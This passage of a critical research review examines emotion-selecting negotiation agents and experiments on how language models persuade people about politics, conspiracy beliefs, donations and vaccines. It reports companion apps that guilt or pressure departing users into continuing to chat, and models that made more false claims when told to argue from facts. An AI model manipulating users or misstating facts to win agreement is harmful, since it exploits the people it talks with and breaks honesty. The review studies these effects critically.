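According to the paper's table, random emotions led to fewer deals but more than halved the repayment time in the deals that closed. Learned emotions improved both the deal rate and the repayment time. This is the group's best evidence that choosing which emotion to express works better than merely expressing emotion, but the paper has a serious inconsistency. The deal rate without emotional instructions is 88.2% in the table and 68.2% in the text. Random emotions lowered the deal rate considerably if the table is right, but raised it slightly if the text is right.

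The headline figures are also misleading. Long and colleagues report an average improvement in the deal rate of 46.2% in the text and 31.1% in the table. Each figure is close to the largest gain for any of the four model pairings, measured against one of the two baselines. The four gains in the table average 21%, or about 14 percentage points. The paper describes no separate set of test cases, so this creditor, too, may have learned from the same negotiations used to test it.

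One learned policy switched from neutral to sadness 96% of the time. It's doubtful that a creditor's sadness would have the same effect on a person. Long and colleagues cite research by Liao and colleagues on real debt collection calls, in which strategies that evoked happiness or fear sped up repayment and those that provoked anger hindered it. That research concerns the debtor's emotions, which a creditor's sadness might not change.

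### Separating the emotion from the wording

*EmoDistill* (Long, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) provides the most informative comparisons. In its system, a selector picks one of 28 emotions at each turn, and a small language model, Qwen2.5-7B, learns to write messages that express that emotion.

Both parts learn from recorded negotiations. For each of four kinds of negotiation, two copies of a larger model, Qwen3.5-Plus, worked through 80 scenarios 100 times each, with random emotions on one side. That made 8,000 negotiations of each kind. The selector then estimates Q(s, e), the return to expect after expressing emotion e in situation s, and V(s), the typical value of that situation. It picks emotions with probability proportional to

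exp(β(Q(s, e) − V(s))).

With β at 3, an emotion that adds 0.5 to the expected return is about 4.5 times as likely as one that adds nothing.

The return rewards concessions by the other side and penalizes the agent's own. Suppose a debtor opens at 120 days and the creditor wants 30, a gap of 90 days. At the third turn, the debtor comes down by 30 days and the creditor goes up by 15. The creditor has gained 30/90 − 15/90, or 0.167, which the program multiplies by 0.9 because later concessions count for less. Reaching agreement adds 2 and failing subtracts 2, a difference of 4. Moving the debtor all the way to the creditor's target adds only about 1, so the selector has a strong incentive to secure some deal.

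The small model learns its wording in two stages. It first imitates the best quarter of the recorded messages. A second round of training makes it more likely to write messages that a model judge rated highly and less likely to write those the judge rated poorly.

Long and colleagues tested each agent on 20 new scenarios of each kind. The main measure, utility, is the share of the gap that the agent closed, and a failed negotiation scores zero. A creditor who got 60 days in the example above would score 60/90, or 67%. Counting failures as zero avoids the problem with averaging discounts over completed deals only.

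| Agent | Debt recovery | Disaster rescue | Hospital scheduling | Student bedtime |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large model, no emotion | 5.0 | 15.0 | 35.0 | 45.9 |
| Large model, random emotions | 40.6 | 10.0 | 30.0 | 43.8 |
| Large model, learned selection | 63.6 | 5.0 | 0.0 | 47.9 |
| Small model, no emotion or training | 8.8 | 37.9 | 40.3 | 15.0 |
| Full system (small model) | 72.2 | 30.0 | 45.0 | 52.6 |

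In disaster rescue, the agent scores higher when it persuades an injured survivor to accept a longer wait, so a higher score isn't always a better outcome for everyone.

The appendix describes the "no emotion" agent as having the emotion "neutral" at every turn. Its prompt may therefore have asked for a neutral tone, in which case the agent doesn't quite show the model's default behavior.

### Which gaps are larger than chance

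An average over only 20 scenarios can be imprecise. Its standard error is the standard deviation of the scores divided by √20. In debt recovery, that is 40.5/√20, or 9.1 points, for random emotions and 3.5 points for no emotion, so the standard error of the difference between the two averages is √(9.1² + 3.5²), or 9.7 points. A difference of less than about two standard errors could easily be due to chance.

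| Debt recovery | Gap in utility | Standard error | Gap ÷ standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random emotions over no emotion | 35.6 | 9.7 | 3.7 |
| Learned selection over random emotions | 23.0 | 12.4 | 1.9 |
| Full system over learned selection | 8.6 | 12.0 | 0.7 |
| Full system over random emotions | 31.6 | 12.3 | 2.6 |

These figures are rough, because all the agents faced the same scenarios and comparing them scenario by scenario could be more precise. Still, the gain from random emotions is clearly larger than chance would explain. The gain from choosing the emotions is slightly too small to distinguish from chance, and the full system's extra gain could easily be due to chance. The full system's score also varied from 69.3 to 82.5 depending on how strongly the second round of training penalized low-rated messages, a wider range than its lead over learned selection.

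Random emotions probably helped the creditor so much because it did so poorly without them. The neutral creditor reached agreement in only half of its negotiations, and those deals closed 10% of the gap on average. With random emotions, the deal rate rose to 85%. In the other three kinds of negotiation, where the neutral agent always reached agreement, agents with random emotions scored slightly lower than neutral ones. This resembles Luca and colleagues' finding that a happy prompt helped most in models that otherwise refused too often.

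Learned selection can make an agent bargain worse, as it did in hospital scheduling, where the hospital wants a later operation date than the patient does. The agent with learned selection reached agreement in all 20 cases after about three rounds, but it scored zero, which means it always accepted the patient's opening date or an even earlier one. The neutral agent got the hospital's target in seven of 20 cases and scored zero in the other 13. If the two agents were equally good, a split as uneven as seven to zero would occur less than 1% of the time. Since the neutral agent already agreed every time, the selector could learn little from the large bonus for agreement here, but that doesn't explain why the agent with learned selection always conceded fully.

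Learned selection also gave inconsistent results against unfamiliar opponents in debt recovery. In these tests, the small model wrote all the creditor's messages.

| Creditor (small model) | Against DeepSeek-V3 | Against Qwen2.5-3B |
|---|---|---|
| No emotion or training | 27.8 | 18.0 |
| Random emotions | 32.8 | not tested |
| Learned selection only | 19.4 | 62.1 |
| Full system | 68.9 | 13.3 |

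Against DeepSeek-V3, learned selection scored below both random emotions and no emotion, though neither gap is clearly larger than chance. Against Qwen2.5-3B, a much smaller opponent, learned selection did very well, but the full system failed three times out of four. The full system also scored 68.9 against GPT-4o, so its wording transfers to at least some large models it hadn't faced before. But the learned emotion policy tripled the score against one opponent and lowered it against another, so the emotions it selects don't work in general.

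### What happens without the emotion

Long and colleagues also trained the small model without emotion labels and ran it without the selector. In debt recovery, utility fell from 69.8 to 55.0 for models with only the first stage of training, and from 72.2 to 38.4 for models with both stages. The first drop is 1.5 standard errors and could be chance, but the second is 2.5 standard errors and probably isn't. The deal rate for models with both stages also fell from 90% to 50%, so Long and colleagues conclude that the explicit emotion makes the agent more reliable.

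The comparison can't isolate the effect of emotion. Each of the 28 instructions names a tone, describes the feeling and hints at what kind of language to use. Removing the instruction also removes the hint and any benefit from getting a fresh instruction at every turn. Because the instructions are similar in length and format, prompt length doesn't explain differences between emotions, but it could still explain a difference between having an instruction and having none.

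The training data put the emotion-free model at a further disadvantage. It learned from messages that a model had written while following emotional instructions, but its training data left those instructions out. If one recorded creditor answered an offer angrily and another answered the same offer sympathetically, the emotion-free model was trained to imitate both without the instruction that explained the difference. Long and colleagues acknowledge this problem in their appendix. A fairer version would learn from negotiations in which the recorded agent had no emotional instructions.

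Mixed results in the other negotiations also complicate the conclusion. With both stages of training, removing the emotion lowered utility from 45.0 to 23.7 in hospital scheduling and from 52.6 to 45.9 in student bedtimes, but raised it from 30.0 to 64.2 in disaster rescue. That gain is about as large as the loss in debt recovery.

A better test would keep the selector and replace the 28 emotions with 28 unemotional tactics, such as restating the deadline or asking about cash flow. The researchers would then record new negotiations and repeat the training. If the tactics worked equally well, the benefit would come from having a range of approaches to choose from, whether or not they were emotional.

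### Rules and advisers

Other systems choose emotions with hand-written rules. *EQ-Negotiator* (Long, Liu and colleagues, 2025) gives a creditor a payoff table for pairs of emotions. For example, two joyful parties get 4 points each, and two angry ones get 1. The creditor normally picks the emotion with the highest payoff, so it answers joy with joy and fear with a neutral tone. When at least four of the debtor's last five messages are negative, it switches to a hidden Markov model, which estimates which of four modes the negotiation is in, such as cooperative or confrontational, and picks the emotion with the best expected result. The starting numbers are assumptions based on psychological theory rather than measurements of what gets debts paid.

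The baseline was the same model without emotional guidance. The deal rate rose from 40% to 70% for Llama-7B, but by only five percentage points for each of the other three models. Long and colleagues report 50 scenarios, but one of the published rates is 85%, and 85% of 50 isn't a whole number. Every published rate is a multiple of 5%, as it would be with 20 scenarios. With 20, even Llama-7B's gain is only two standard errors. There was no random-emotion control, so a weak model may have benefited from more detailed instructions rather than from the choice of emotion.

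*EmoMAS* (Long, Liu and Xu, 2026) combines three advisers. One uses the payoff table, one learns from rewards during the negotiation, and one is a language model that judges which emotion would be psychologically plausible. A coordinator gives more weight to advisers whose earlier advice went well. The baselines include each adviser alone, a model with no emotional guidance, and a model prompted to choose its own emotional strategy.

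In debt recovery with GPT-4o-mini, the combined system reached agreement every time, compared with 90% for the unguided model, but their outcome scores were almost the same, at 14.8 (95% interval 10.0 to 21.2) and 14.5 (9.7 to 20.1). In disaster rescue, the deal rate rose from 25% to 65%, but the outcome score only rose from 21.6 to 26.7, again with widely overlapping intervals.

Choosing emotions by a plausible rule can be much worse than not choosing them at all. In hospital scheduling with GPT-4o-mini, the unguided model reached agreement 86% of the time, but with any single adviser it did so only 40% to 46% of the time. The combined system reached agreement 84% of the time, no better than the unguided model. In the student bedtime scenario, asking the model to choose an emotional strategy raised the outcome score from 57.3 to 71.3, most of the way to the combined system's 75.6.

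The sample sizes are again unclear. Long and colleagues report 100 scenarios per setting, but several of the outcome scores for hospital scheduling, including 85.7% and 57.1%, are exact sevenths. Averages over 100 scenarios would be unlikely to produce those values, so some of these results may rest on very few negotiations.

### Reasoning modelled on the MSCEIT

The main project from outside the Cambridge group is *PRISMA* (Kajare, Priya and colleagues, 2026), from two Indian Institutes of Technology. It trains a model to work through the four branches of the MSCEIT, the ability test of emotional intelligence, before each reply. The model names the other person's emotion, explains its cause, considers the situation from another viewpoint, and picks one of 12 strategies for managing the emotion. If a job candidate confidently asks for a high salary, the model might infer a wish for recognition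 and make an offer that emphasizes promotion. PRISMA is designed to manage the other side's emotions, whereas the other systems choose an emotion to display.

ChatGPT generated the training conversations, 840 about job offers and 1,648 about dividing camping supplies. A version of Llama 2 first learned to imitate them. The model then generated several lines of reasoning for each reply, and further training favored the reasoning that led to replies resembling ChatGPT's.

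Kajare and colleagues compared PRISMA with ten baselines, including plain fine-tuning, a version fine-tuned with attention to emotion, and reinforcement learning from human feedback. Human raters scored six of the systems from 1 to 5 on how effectively they bargained. In job negotiations, plain fine-tuning scored 3.30, the emotion-aware version 3.95, reinforcement learning 4.18 and PRISMA 4.36. PRISMA also received the highest ratings for fairness.

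These ratings measure how the bargaining looked to evaluators. The main results include no deal rates, salaries or shares of the supplies, so they can't show that PRISMA gets better deals. The automatic scores are even weaker evidence of that, since several measure how closely the wording matches the reference replies, and training rewarded that match. When Kajare and colleagues removed the steps for choosing and justifying a strategy, the score for consistency with the intended strategy fell from 0.823 to 0.741, which suggests that these steps shape the replies. But the researchers didn't give the model the MSCEIT or any similar test, so we don't know whether practicing the four branches raised its emotional intelligence.

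### Choice, change or training

Of these projects, only EmoDistill has enough published comparisons to estimate where the gain comes from. Averaging utility over the four kinds of negotiation avoids relying on debt recovery alone, where the neutral agent was unusually weak.

| Agent | Average utility | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Large model, no emotion | 25.2 | 3.6 |
| Large model, random emotions | 31.1 | 4.2 |
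| Large model, learned selection | 29.1 | 3.0 |
| Small model, no emotion or training | 25.5 | 4.0 |
| Small model, trained without emotion | 43.1 | 4.4 |
| Small model, full system | 50.0 | 4.6 |

On average, learned selection scored two points below random emotions, with a standard error of about five, because its failure in hospital scheduling cancelled out its success in debt recovery. Learned selection might still help in some settings, as it did against Qwen2.5-3B, but Long and colleagues did not compare it with random emotions there. The favorable comparison in EmoDebt depends on a paper that gives two different baselines.

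Any change of stance seems to help when the neutral agent is failing. Long and colleagues also tested each of the 28 emotions on its own in debt recovery, and several did significantly better than neutral even after a strict correction for multiple comparisons. That test used a model judge's ratings of each message rather than final deals. Averaged over all four kinds of negotiation, random emotions scored about six points higher than no emotion, a difference close to one standard error.

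Most of the gain came from training without emotion labels, which improved the small model by about 18 points, compared with 24 for the full system. The difference is about one standard error, so it is unclear whether emotion contributed to it. Emotion may also account for some of the 18 points, because the model learned from emotionally worded messages and may have kept their tone. Readers could check this by labelling the emotions in its replies.

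Standard training methods also did well without a specially designed pipeline. On 100 new debt cases against DeepSeek-V3, the full system scored 65.1, and six models trained on the same data with three general-purpose methods scored between 39.8 and 58.3. The best two were within eight points of the full system, and their differences from it weren't statistically significant on the main test. It isn't clear whether the six models also had emotional instructions.

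The most useful missing comparison would test the fully trained small model with random emotions in place of the selector's choices. With everything else unchanged, any drop in utility would measure how much the selector helps. Because the scores vary so much, reliably detecting a ten-point difference would take about 250 scenarios per agent instead of 20. Long and colleagues put the cost of their main evaluation at about $3.50, so a test twelve times larger would still cost less than $50.

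## Persuasion and compliance experiments with people

Tens of thousands of people have taken part in persuasion experiments with language models, which gives this research a big advantage over research on bargaining. Few of these experiments vary only the emotional tone of a message. Most compare a model that argues from facts with one that tells stories, listens or builds rapport, so we often have to infer the effect of emotion from comparisons that also change the content.

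### Eight ways to argue about politics

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, ran three experiments with 76,977 adults in the UK. Participants rated their agreement with statements about a political issue on a scale from 0 to 100, discussed the issue with a model that argued for one side, and rated the statements again. The 19 models ranged from small open ones to GPT-4.5 and Grok-3. The conversations covered 707 issues in total and lasted an average of seven turns and nine minutes. A control group rated the statements without a persuasive conversation.

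Each conversation used one of eight prompts, picked at random.

| Prompt | What the model has to do |
|---|---|
| Information | Present many facts and pieces of evidence |
| Deep canvassing | Draw out the person's views and listen before arguing |
| Storytelling | Share personal experiences and build a narrative |
| Norms | Show that other people agree |
| Moral reframing | Connect the position to the person's core moral values |
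| Debate | Use rhetoric drawn from debates in the UK Parliament |
| Mega | Choose freely among the strategies above |
| Basic | Be as persuasive as possible |

None of these prompts names an emotion for the model to express, such as anger or sadness. Deep canvassing comes closest to an empathetic manner. Storytelling and moral reframing are partly emotional, since a story about hardship or an appeal to loyalty usually evokes emotion. The information, norms and basic prompts aren't emotional, and the debate and mega prompts mix approaches.

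The basic prompt, which gave the model no strategy, shifted attitudes by 8.3 points, and the information prompt shifted them by 10.6. The next-best prompt beat the basic one by only 1.4 points. Deep canvassing, which told the model to listen first, and moral reframing both did significantly worse than the basic prompt.

Hackenburg and colleagues attribute the success of the information prompt to the number of factual claims the model made. The March 2025 version of GPT-4o made more than 25 checkable claims per conversation with this prompt and fewer than 10 with the others. Across the eight prompts, each extra claim was associated with 0.30 points more persuasion. The correlation was 0.76, but its 95% interval runs from 0.05 to 0.99 because there were only eight prompts.

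The researchers also trained a model to predict which replies would change people's minds, and used it to pick the best of at least 12 candidate replies at each turn. This made open models 2.3 points more persuasive but added only about 1.2 claims per conversation. At 0.30 points per claim, those claims would account for about a third of a point, so most of the gain must have come from something else, which could include tone.

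It also isn't clear why deep canvassing did badly. An empathetic manner may put people off, or it may leave fewer turns for evidence. A model that asks questions in three of its seven turns has only four left to present facts. If the second explanation is right, a model could be warm and factual at once without being less persuasive.

Models were less accurate when prompted to rely on facts. GPT-4o's share of accurate claims fell from 78% with other prompts to 62% with the information prompt, and GPT-4.5's fell from 70% to 56% in one experiment and from 82% to 72% in another. The false claims themselves don't seem to have helped persuasion. When Hackenburg and colleagues told a large Llama model to make information up, it made more false claims but was no more persuasive.

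### Taking the facts away

Another way to test how well a pleasant manner persuades is to forbid the model from using facts. Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025) did this in *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, before the 2025 elections in Canada (1,530 participants) and Poland (2,118). Each participant talked with a model that argued for one of two leading candidates, and rated the candidates against each other on a 100-point scale before and after the conversation.

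Both versions of the prompt told the model to be positive and respectful, to use analogies and metaphors, and to begin by gently acknowledging the person's views. The no-facts version also banned specific facts, counterevidence and any persuasion based on reasons.

| Candidate the model argued for | Shift toward the candidate, with facts | Shift without facts |
|---|---|---|
| Mark Carney (Canada) | 4.6 | 2.0 |
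| Pierre Poilievre (Canada) | 5.2 | 2.5 |
| Rafał Trzaskowski (Poland) | 5.2 | 1.9 |
| Karol Nawrocki (Poland) | 5.2 | 0.4 |

Comparing people who talked with opposing models gives a cleaner estimate, because it cancels out any change that would have happened anyway. In Canada, the models moved the two groups 10.0 points apart with facts and 4.2 without. In Poland, the figures were 9.9 and 2.2. Banning facts removed 59% of the effect in Canada and 78% in Poland. The pro-Nawrocki model without facts moved Nawrocki's own supporters 3.3 points toward his opponent. Some of that shift may be an artifact, because committed supporters start near the end of the scale, where random variation in their answers can only move them toward the middle.

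A model without facts isn't the same as an emotional one. The prompt told it to keep things general, which probably made it vague, and a moving story about a nurse who can't afford her rent might have been more persuasive. The restricted model also probably still made factual claims, but in about half as many messages. Lin and colleagues have accuracy ratings for 2,978 messages from the Canadian model with facts and 1,497 from the one without, although the two groups were almost the same size.

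Another version of the Polish experiment provides better evidence on rapport. It left out personalization, which reduced the empathetic listening, rapport building and storytelling in the conversations. The effect fell by 1.6 points (95% interval from a 6.0-point loss to a 2.9-point gain), compared with 7.7 points when the model had to avoid facts. Rapport may therefore contribute something, but facts appear to matter more.

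### Conspiracy theories

In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024) had 2,190 people who believed a conspiracy theory discuss it with GPT-4 Turbo. Their belief fell by about 20%. The model was both polite and well-informed, so either quality could have caused the drop.

In a follow-up, *Just the facts*, 1,297 people each had one of eight versions of the conversation with GPT-4. Belief still fell when the model was brief, when people knew that it was meant to change their minds, when they had to debate it, and when it offered facts without otherwise trying to persuade. The only version that failed was the one where the model tried to persuade people without counterevidence.

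David Rand, one of the researchers, describes a more direct test of rapport in a Nieman Lab article. When the team told the model to stop building rapport and just present the facts, it worked equally well. Rand concluded that "the politeness isn't key", but expected an outright rude model to do worse. The effect doesn't seem to depend on people believing they are talking with an AI either. *Dialogues with Large Language Models reduce conspiracy beliefs*, an experiment with 955 people, found that the conversations also work when people think they are talking with a human.

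*Just the facts* also reports that people who felt persuaded overwhelmingly credited the model's rational, evidence-based approach. These self-reports are weaker support than the comparison of the eight versions, because they rely on people's insight into their own reasons, and most people would rather believe that evidence changed their mind than that a friendly tone did.

Factual arguments may also work unusually well against conspiracy theories, because evidence can settle questions such as whether a moon landing happened. Emotion may have more influence on questions that evidence can't settle, such as how much of one's income to give to strangers.

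### Interviewing people about their own reasons

Some psychologists would expect listening to persuade people better than arguing, because people who hear an unwelcome argument think of objections to it. Motivational interviewing, a technique that therapists use, avoids this by asking questions that lead people to find their own reasons to change. In *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025) predicted that motivational interviewing would be the most persuasive of four strategies. The others were one generic message, one message tailored to the person, and a six-turn conversation in which GPT-4 argued its case directly.

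The researchers tested all four strategies on 1,862 Americans who discussed immigration and 1,819 who discussed teachers' political views in the classroom. They generally moved people's attitudes 2.5 to 4 percentage points against their starting position. Motivational interviewing was often the weakest, and it had no significant effect on immigration attitudes. The other three did about equally well, and the experiment was large enough to detect differences of about two points.

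This fits the idea that content matters most. When Argyle and colleagues had GPT-4o summarize the core argument of each message or conversation, the summaries were similar across the four strategies, so we would expect similar effects. But the interviewing model offered no new information or arguments of its own. As with deep canvassing, the more empathetic approach was also the less informative one, so we can't tell from this experiment whether its empathy or its lack of information limited its effect.

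Hackenburg and colleagues found that a conversation was 41% to 52% more persuasive than a single 200-word message, whereas Argyle and colleagues found no clear advantage. Hackenburg's team used newer models and allowed up to ten turns, which left more room for facts.

Listening may improve relations between opponents even if it doesn't change opinions. In the classroom experiment, both kinds of conversation made people more willing to see the other side as reasonable and worthy of respect, but the single messages didn't. Neither kind of conversation had this effect when the topic was immigration. Argyle and colleagues suggest that the conversations about schools worked because tolerance was one of the model's arguments, which again points to content as the cause.

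### The same arguments in a warm or neutral tone

To isolate the effect of tone, researchers have to keep the arguments the same. *Personalized to Persuade* (Yazan, Verberne and Situmeang, 2026) did this in an experiment with 407 people and an assistant based on GPT-5.4. Participants read about a fictional city that plans to build automatic flood barriers. Experts recommend setting money aside for the project's risks, which would leave less for other public services. Participants decided whether to approve the budget and rated their confidence in the experts' evaluation. They then talked with the assistant, which presented the same prepared counterarguments to everyone, and decided again.

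The assistant came in four versions. The neutral one answered in a sentence, gave three bullet points and encouraged the person to reconsider. The warm one had the same structure but opened with a greeting that praised the question, such as "Great question", and added emojis. The tailored one explained the arguments with analogies from the person's job, studies or hobbies, and the fourth was both warm and tailored.

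The neutral assistant was the most persuasive, as measured by the change in people's confidence in the experts. Warmth alone and tailoring alone each made the assistant less persuasive. Combining them restored the effect but didn't raise it above the neutral version's. The arguments were identical, so a shortage of facts can't explain why the warm assistant did worse.

The experiment tested only a superficial kind of warmth, though. Praise and emojis may seem flippant in a discussion of flooding, and sober concern for the people at risk might work better. Yazan and colleagues also found that people who trusted the assistant more changed their confidence more, but they detected no effect of warmth through trust. The results are evidence against the idea that adding friendly phrases is an easy way to become more persuasive, but not against every emotional tone.

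*Do Emotions Really Affect Argument Convincingness?* (2025) reports slightly more favorable results. It compared versions of English and German arguments that differed in emotional intensity but kept the same meaning. In more than half of the cases, the intensity didn't affect how convincing people found the argument. When it did, emotion helped more often than it hurt. However, people can find an argument convincing without changing their minds.

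Prompting a model for emotion can also change other features of its message. *Mind What You Ask For* (2025) analyzed the language of persuasive messages from models and found that prompts for emotional persuasion produced more markers of rational language than prompts for rational persuasion did. An experimenter who found that the emotional prompt worked better might therefore credit the emotion, even though the message also contained more rational language. Checking that the message sounds emotional wouldn't reveal this problem.

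### Donations, debts and sales

Charities often use emotional appeals, so donation requests are a natural way to test whether emotion affects compliance. In *The Bots of Persuasion*, Genç, Niforatos and colleagues (2026) had 360 people each talk with one of eight agents about giving to a charity. Each agent was optimistic or pessimistic, authoritative or submissive, and emotional or rational. The researchers predicted that the optimistic, authoritative and emotional agents would do better.

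The agents' overall personality had no effect on donation decisions. People who talked with a pessimistic agent tended to donate more, even though they felt worse, felt less attached to the cause, and rated the agent as less trustworthy and less competent.

This is puzzling, because people who trusted the agent more, or thought it more competent, were also more likely to give. Pessimism may slightly reduce trust in the agent but also encourage giving, either by making the need seem greater or by leaving people in a bad mood that they can relieve by donating. Genç and colleagues warn that designers could exploit this, which is a reasonable concern, but the evidence for it is weak. About 180 people talked with a pessimistic agent and 180 with an optimistic one. If around half of people donate, an experiment of that size can reliably detect only differences of about 15 percentage points or more.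 The experiment also had no neutral agent, so pessimism might have raised donations or optimism might have lowered them.

Earlier work is inconclusive. Genç and colleagues describe one of their previous experiments inconsistently. They report in one passage that optimistic framing made people more inclined to donate, and in another that it affected only trust. Yazan and colleagues cite research in which people who perceived a chatbot as warm were more likely to give when it asked for a donation. This is a correlation, and it may arise because generous people judge chatbots more kindly.

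Liao and colleagues studied real debt collection calls but didn't compare two tones of the same language model, so we can't use their results to predict how much a sympathetic or stern chatbot would collect. For sales, Genç and colleagues cite a study by Meng and colleagues in which a chatbot's proactivity affected people's intention to buy. We can't infer from this whether a chatbot's emotional tone affects actual purchases.

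### Vaccination

The clearest evidence that a chatbot can change behavior comes from a trial in China that didn't vary tone. *A vaccine chatbot intervention for parents to improve HPV vaccination uptake* covers 2,671 parents of girls aged 12 to 15, most of whom would have to pay for the vaccine themselves. Researchers gave parents in a randomly chosen half of 180 school classes access to a chatbot for two weeks. In that time, 7.1% of them had their daughter vaccinated or booked an appointment, compared with 1.8% of parents who received usual care.

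The chatbot also raised the share of parents who consulted a health professional about the vaccine from 17.6% to 49.1%, and parents learned more about vaccines. That suggests information played a part, but using the chatbot for two weeks also served as a reminder. Testing whether tone mattered would have required a second chatbot that gave the same information in a different tone.

In *A field test of empathetic refutational and motivational interviewing*, 30 Romanian general practitioners talked with 334 patients who were hesitant about a vaccine. Some of the doctors were trained in motivational interviewing, some in a technique that combines empathy with refuting false beliefs, and some had no training. Patients whose doctors used the empathy-and-refutation technique became more positive about vaccines and more willing to get one, but a larger share of the motivational interviewers' patients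 booked an appointment.

If that result holds up, the best way to change an attitude isn't always the best way to get people to act. With only about ten doctors per group, a few unusually good ones could have produced the difference. Still, motivational interviewing did poorly in Argyle and colleagues' experiments, which measured attitudes and voting intentions, but well in a study that measured bookings, so results on attitudes alone aren't enough to rule it out for chatbots.

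### Guilt at the goodbye

Companion apps give people an artificial friend or partner, and their makers have an interest in keeping the conversation going. In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, De Freitas and colleagues (2025) studied what these apps write when a user says goodbye. They collected 200 replies from each of six apps, including Character.ai, Talkie and PolyBuzz. A GPT model played the user, exchanged four messages with the app and then sent a farewell.

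Two coders labeled the replies for six manipulative tactics, which included implying that the user's departure would hurt the companion, pressuring the user with questions, and carrying on as if the user had never said goodbye. More than a third of the 1,200 replies used at least one tactic. These were responses to scripted goodbyes, with a model writing the user's side after a very short acquaintance. The rate may be higher or lower for people who have used an app for months.

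The researchers then tested the tactics on 3,300 American adults. Compared with a plain goodbye, manipulative replies increased engagement after the farewell by up to 14 times. The multiple is large partly because people normally do so little after saying goodbye. If the average user sent one message for every five goodbyes, a fourteenfold increase would mean fewer than three messages per goodbye.

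Engagement increased because people were curious or angry, not because they were enjoying themselves. A companion that hints at something the user is about to miss arouses curiosity, which has little to do with guilt or neediness. A user who writes back to complain about being pestered also counts as engaged. So we can't credit the whole increase to the companion's display of emotion.

People who received these tactics also felt more manipulated, and were more inclined to stop using the app and to speak badly of it. Needy and coercive replies caused the strongest backlash. A company that uses such tactics may therefore gain a few more messages but lose the customer later. Anger in negotiation carries a similar risk, because it can win a concession but end the relationship.

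### Ratings, attitudes and actions

These experiments measure three outcomes: whether people rate a message as persuasive, whether it changes their attitude, and whether they act. The table groups by outcome the comparisons that come closest to testing an emotional or empathetic message against a neutral one.

| Outcome | Experiment | Comparison | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rating | *Do Emotions Really Affect Argument Convincingness?* | More or less emotional versions of an argument | No difference in over half of cases; otherwise emotion helped more often than it hurt |
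| Attitude | Hackenburg and colleagues | Deep canvassing or the basic prompt | Deep canvassing did significantly worse |
| Attitude | Argyle and colleagues | Motivational interviewing or direct argument | Interviewing was often weaker |
| Attitude | Lin and colleagues, Poland | Less rapport and tailoring, or the usual amount | 1.6 points less persuasive, not significant |
| Attitude | Yazan and colleagues | Warm or neutral, with the same arguments | The neutral version did better |
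| Decision | Yazan and colleagues | Warm or neutral, with the same arguments | No detectable difference |
| Donation | Genç and colleagues | Eight agent personalities | No overall effect; pessimistic agents tended to get more |
| Staying in a chat | De Freitas and colleagues | Manipulative or plain goodbye | Up to 14 times more engagement |

Emotion is least effective at changing attitudes, and its only large effect is on whether people keep chatting. This pattern could be a coincidence because the comparisons differ in so many other ways, but there are good reasons to treat the outcomes separately.

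People's ratings of a message can be a poor guide to its effect on their attitudes. *LLM-generated messages can persuade humans on policy issues* notes that people who view a message more positively don't necessarily change their minds about the issue. In *Beyond One-Way Influence* (2025), where people debated with a model, a change of stance followed 50% of the model's logical appeals, but people rated only 34% of those appeals as persuasive. They rated personal stories as persuasive most often, at 50%. A developer who optimized for ratings would therefore choose stories, though logic may change as many minds. These figures cover only people who ended up changing their opinion, so they don't measure how often either strategy works in general.

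People's ratings of a chatbot also don't always show whether it changed their attitudes. In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026), 53 people talked with a control chatbot and with one designed to shift their moral judgments. The second chatbot changed their judgments, but they rated the two about equally likeable and convincing. The paper's conclusion from these ratings that people weren't aware of the influence is too strong, since people can notice an attempt to persuade them and still like the chatbot, and 53 people are too few to rule out a small difference in ratings.

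Attitudes and decisions also do not always change together. In every version of Yazan and colleagues' experiment, most people who had first approved the budget rejected it after talking with the assistant, whatever its tone. With about 100 people per version, the experiment could easily have missed a ten-point difference in decisions. It gives a company that cares only about the decision no evidence for or against warmth.

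Lin and colleagues found a similar pattern for voting intentions. Banning facts reduced the models' effect on how people said they would vote in all four comparisons, but only the drop for Poilievre, from 9.8 to 2.9 percentage points, was significant. The evidence that facts matter more than manner is therefore strong for preferences but less certain for voting intentions. Neither measure records how people actually voted.

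### Whether short text chats underrate emotion

These experiments may understate the effect of emotional persuasion. Most of the models exchanged text with people for only a few minutes, whereas a human fundraiser has a voice and a face, and a companion app has months to build a bond.

The lack of voices and faces matters most when researchers compare AI with people. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) tested AI against elite competitive debaters, including four world champions, and the AI changed more minds. Debaters train for speaking aloud, where they can use timing and tone of voice, so the result may not hold in a live debate.

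The possibility that text weakens emotion matters less when a comparison uses the same model in the same medium on both sides. Yazan and colleagues' warm assistant did worse than the neutral one, whereas the two should have done about equally well if text merely weakened emotion. In De Melo and colleagues' bargaining experiment, typed expressions of emotion had similar effects to animated faces.

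The shortness of the experiments is a more serious limitation. Several researchers have checked whether the effects last:

- In one of Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments, 36% to 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained after a month.
- The reduction in conspiracy beliefs that Costello and colleagues found was still there after two months.
- Lin and colleagues also surveyed Americans who had talked with a model about the 2024 presidential election, and Scientific American reports that many still felt persuaded a month later.

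These figures cover persuasive conversations in general, so they don't show whether emotional appeals fade faster than factual ones. The elaboration likelihood model, a well-known theory of persuasion, predicts that they do, because people who think carefully about an argument change their minds more durably than people who respond to surface cues such as a pleasant tone. If so, facts would look even better in a longer follow-up. But emotional influence seems most likely when someone has confided in the same chatbot every night for a year, which a single session can't test.

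Emotion could also be at a disadvantage when people know they are being persuaded. Nature Asia (2025) notes that Lin and colleagues' participants knew the AI would try to persuade them. In *Just the facts*, evidence worked despite this knowledge, which makes sense because a fact can be true whatever the speaker's motive. Sympathy is much less convincing from somebody who openly wants your vote. Emotion might work better than it did in these experiments when people don't suspect a motive.

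The strongest reason to think that emotion matters more outside the laboratory is that people can ignore the chatbot. Hackenburg and colleagues doubt that many people would choose to have a demanding political discussion outside a survey. Suppose a factual chatbot shifts attitudes by 10.6 points but only 20% of people stay to talk, while a friendlier one shifts them by 8.3 points and 30% stay. The average shift per person approached is then 2.1 points for the factual chatbot and 2.5 for the friendlier one. Bargaining involves a similar tradeoff when a tough negotiator gets better prices but closes fewer deals. Participants in Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments could leave after two turns and still collect their fee, yet they stayed for seven on average, so boredom may be less of a problem than this example assumes.

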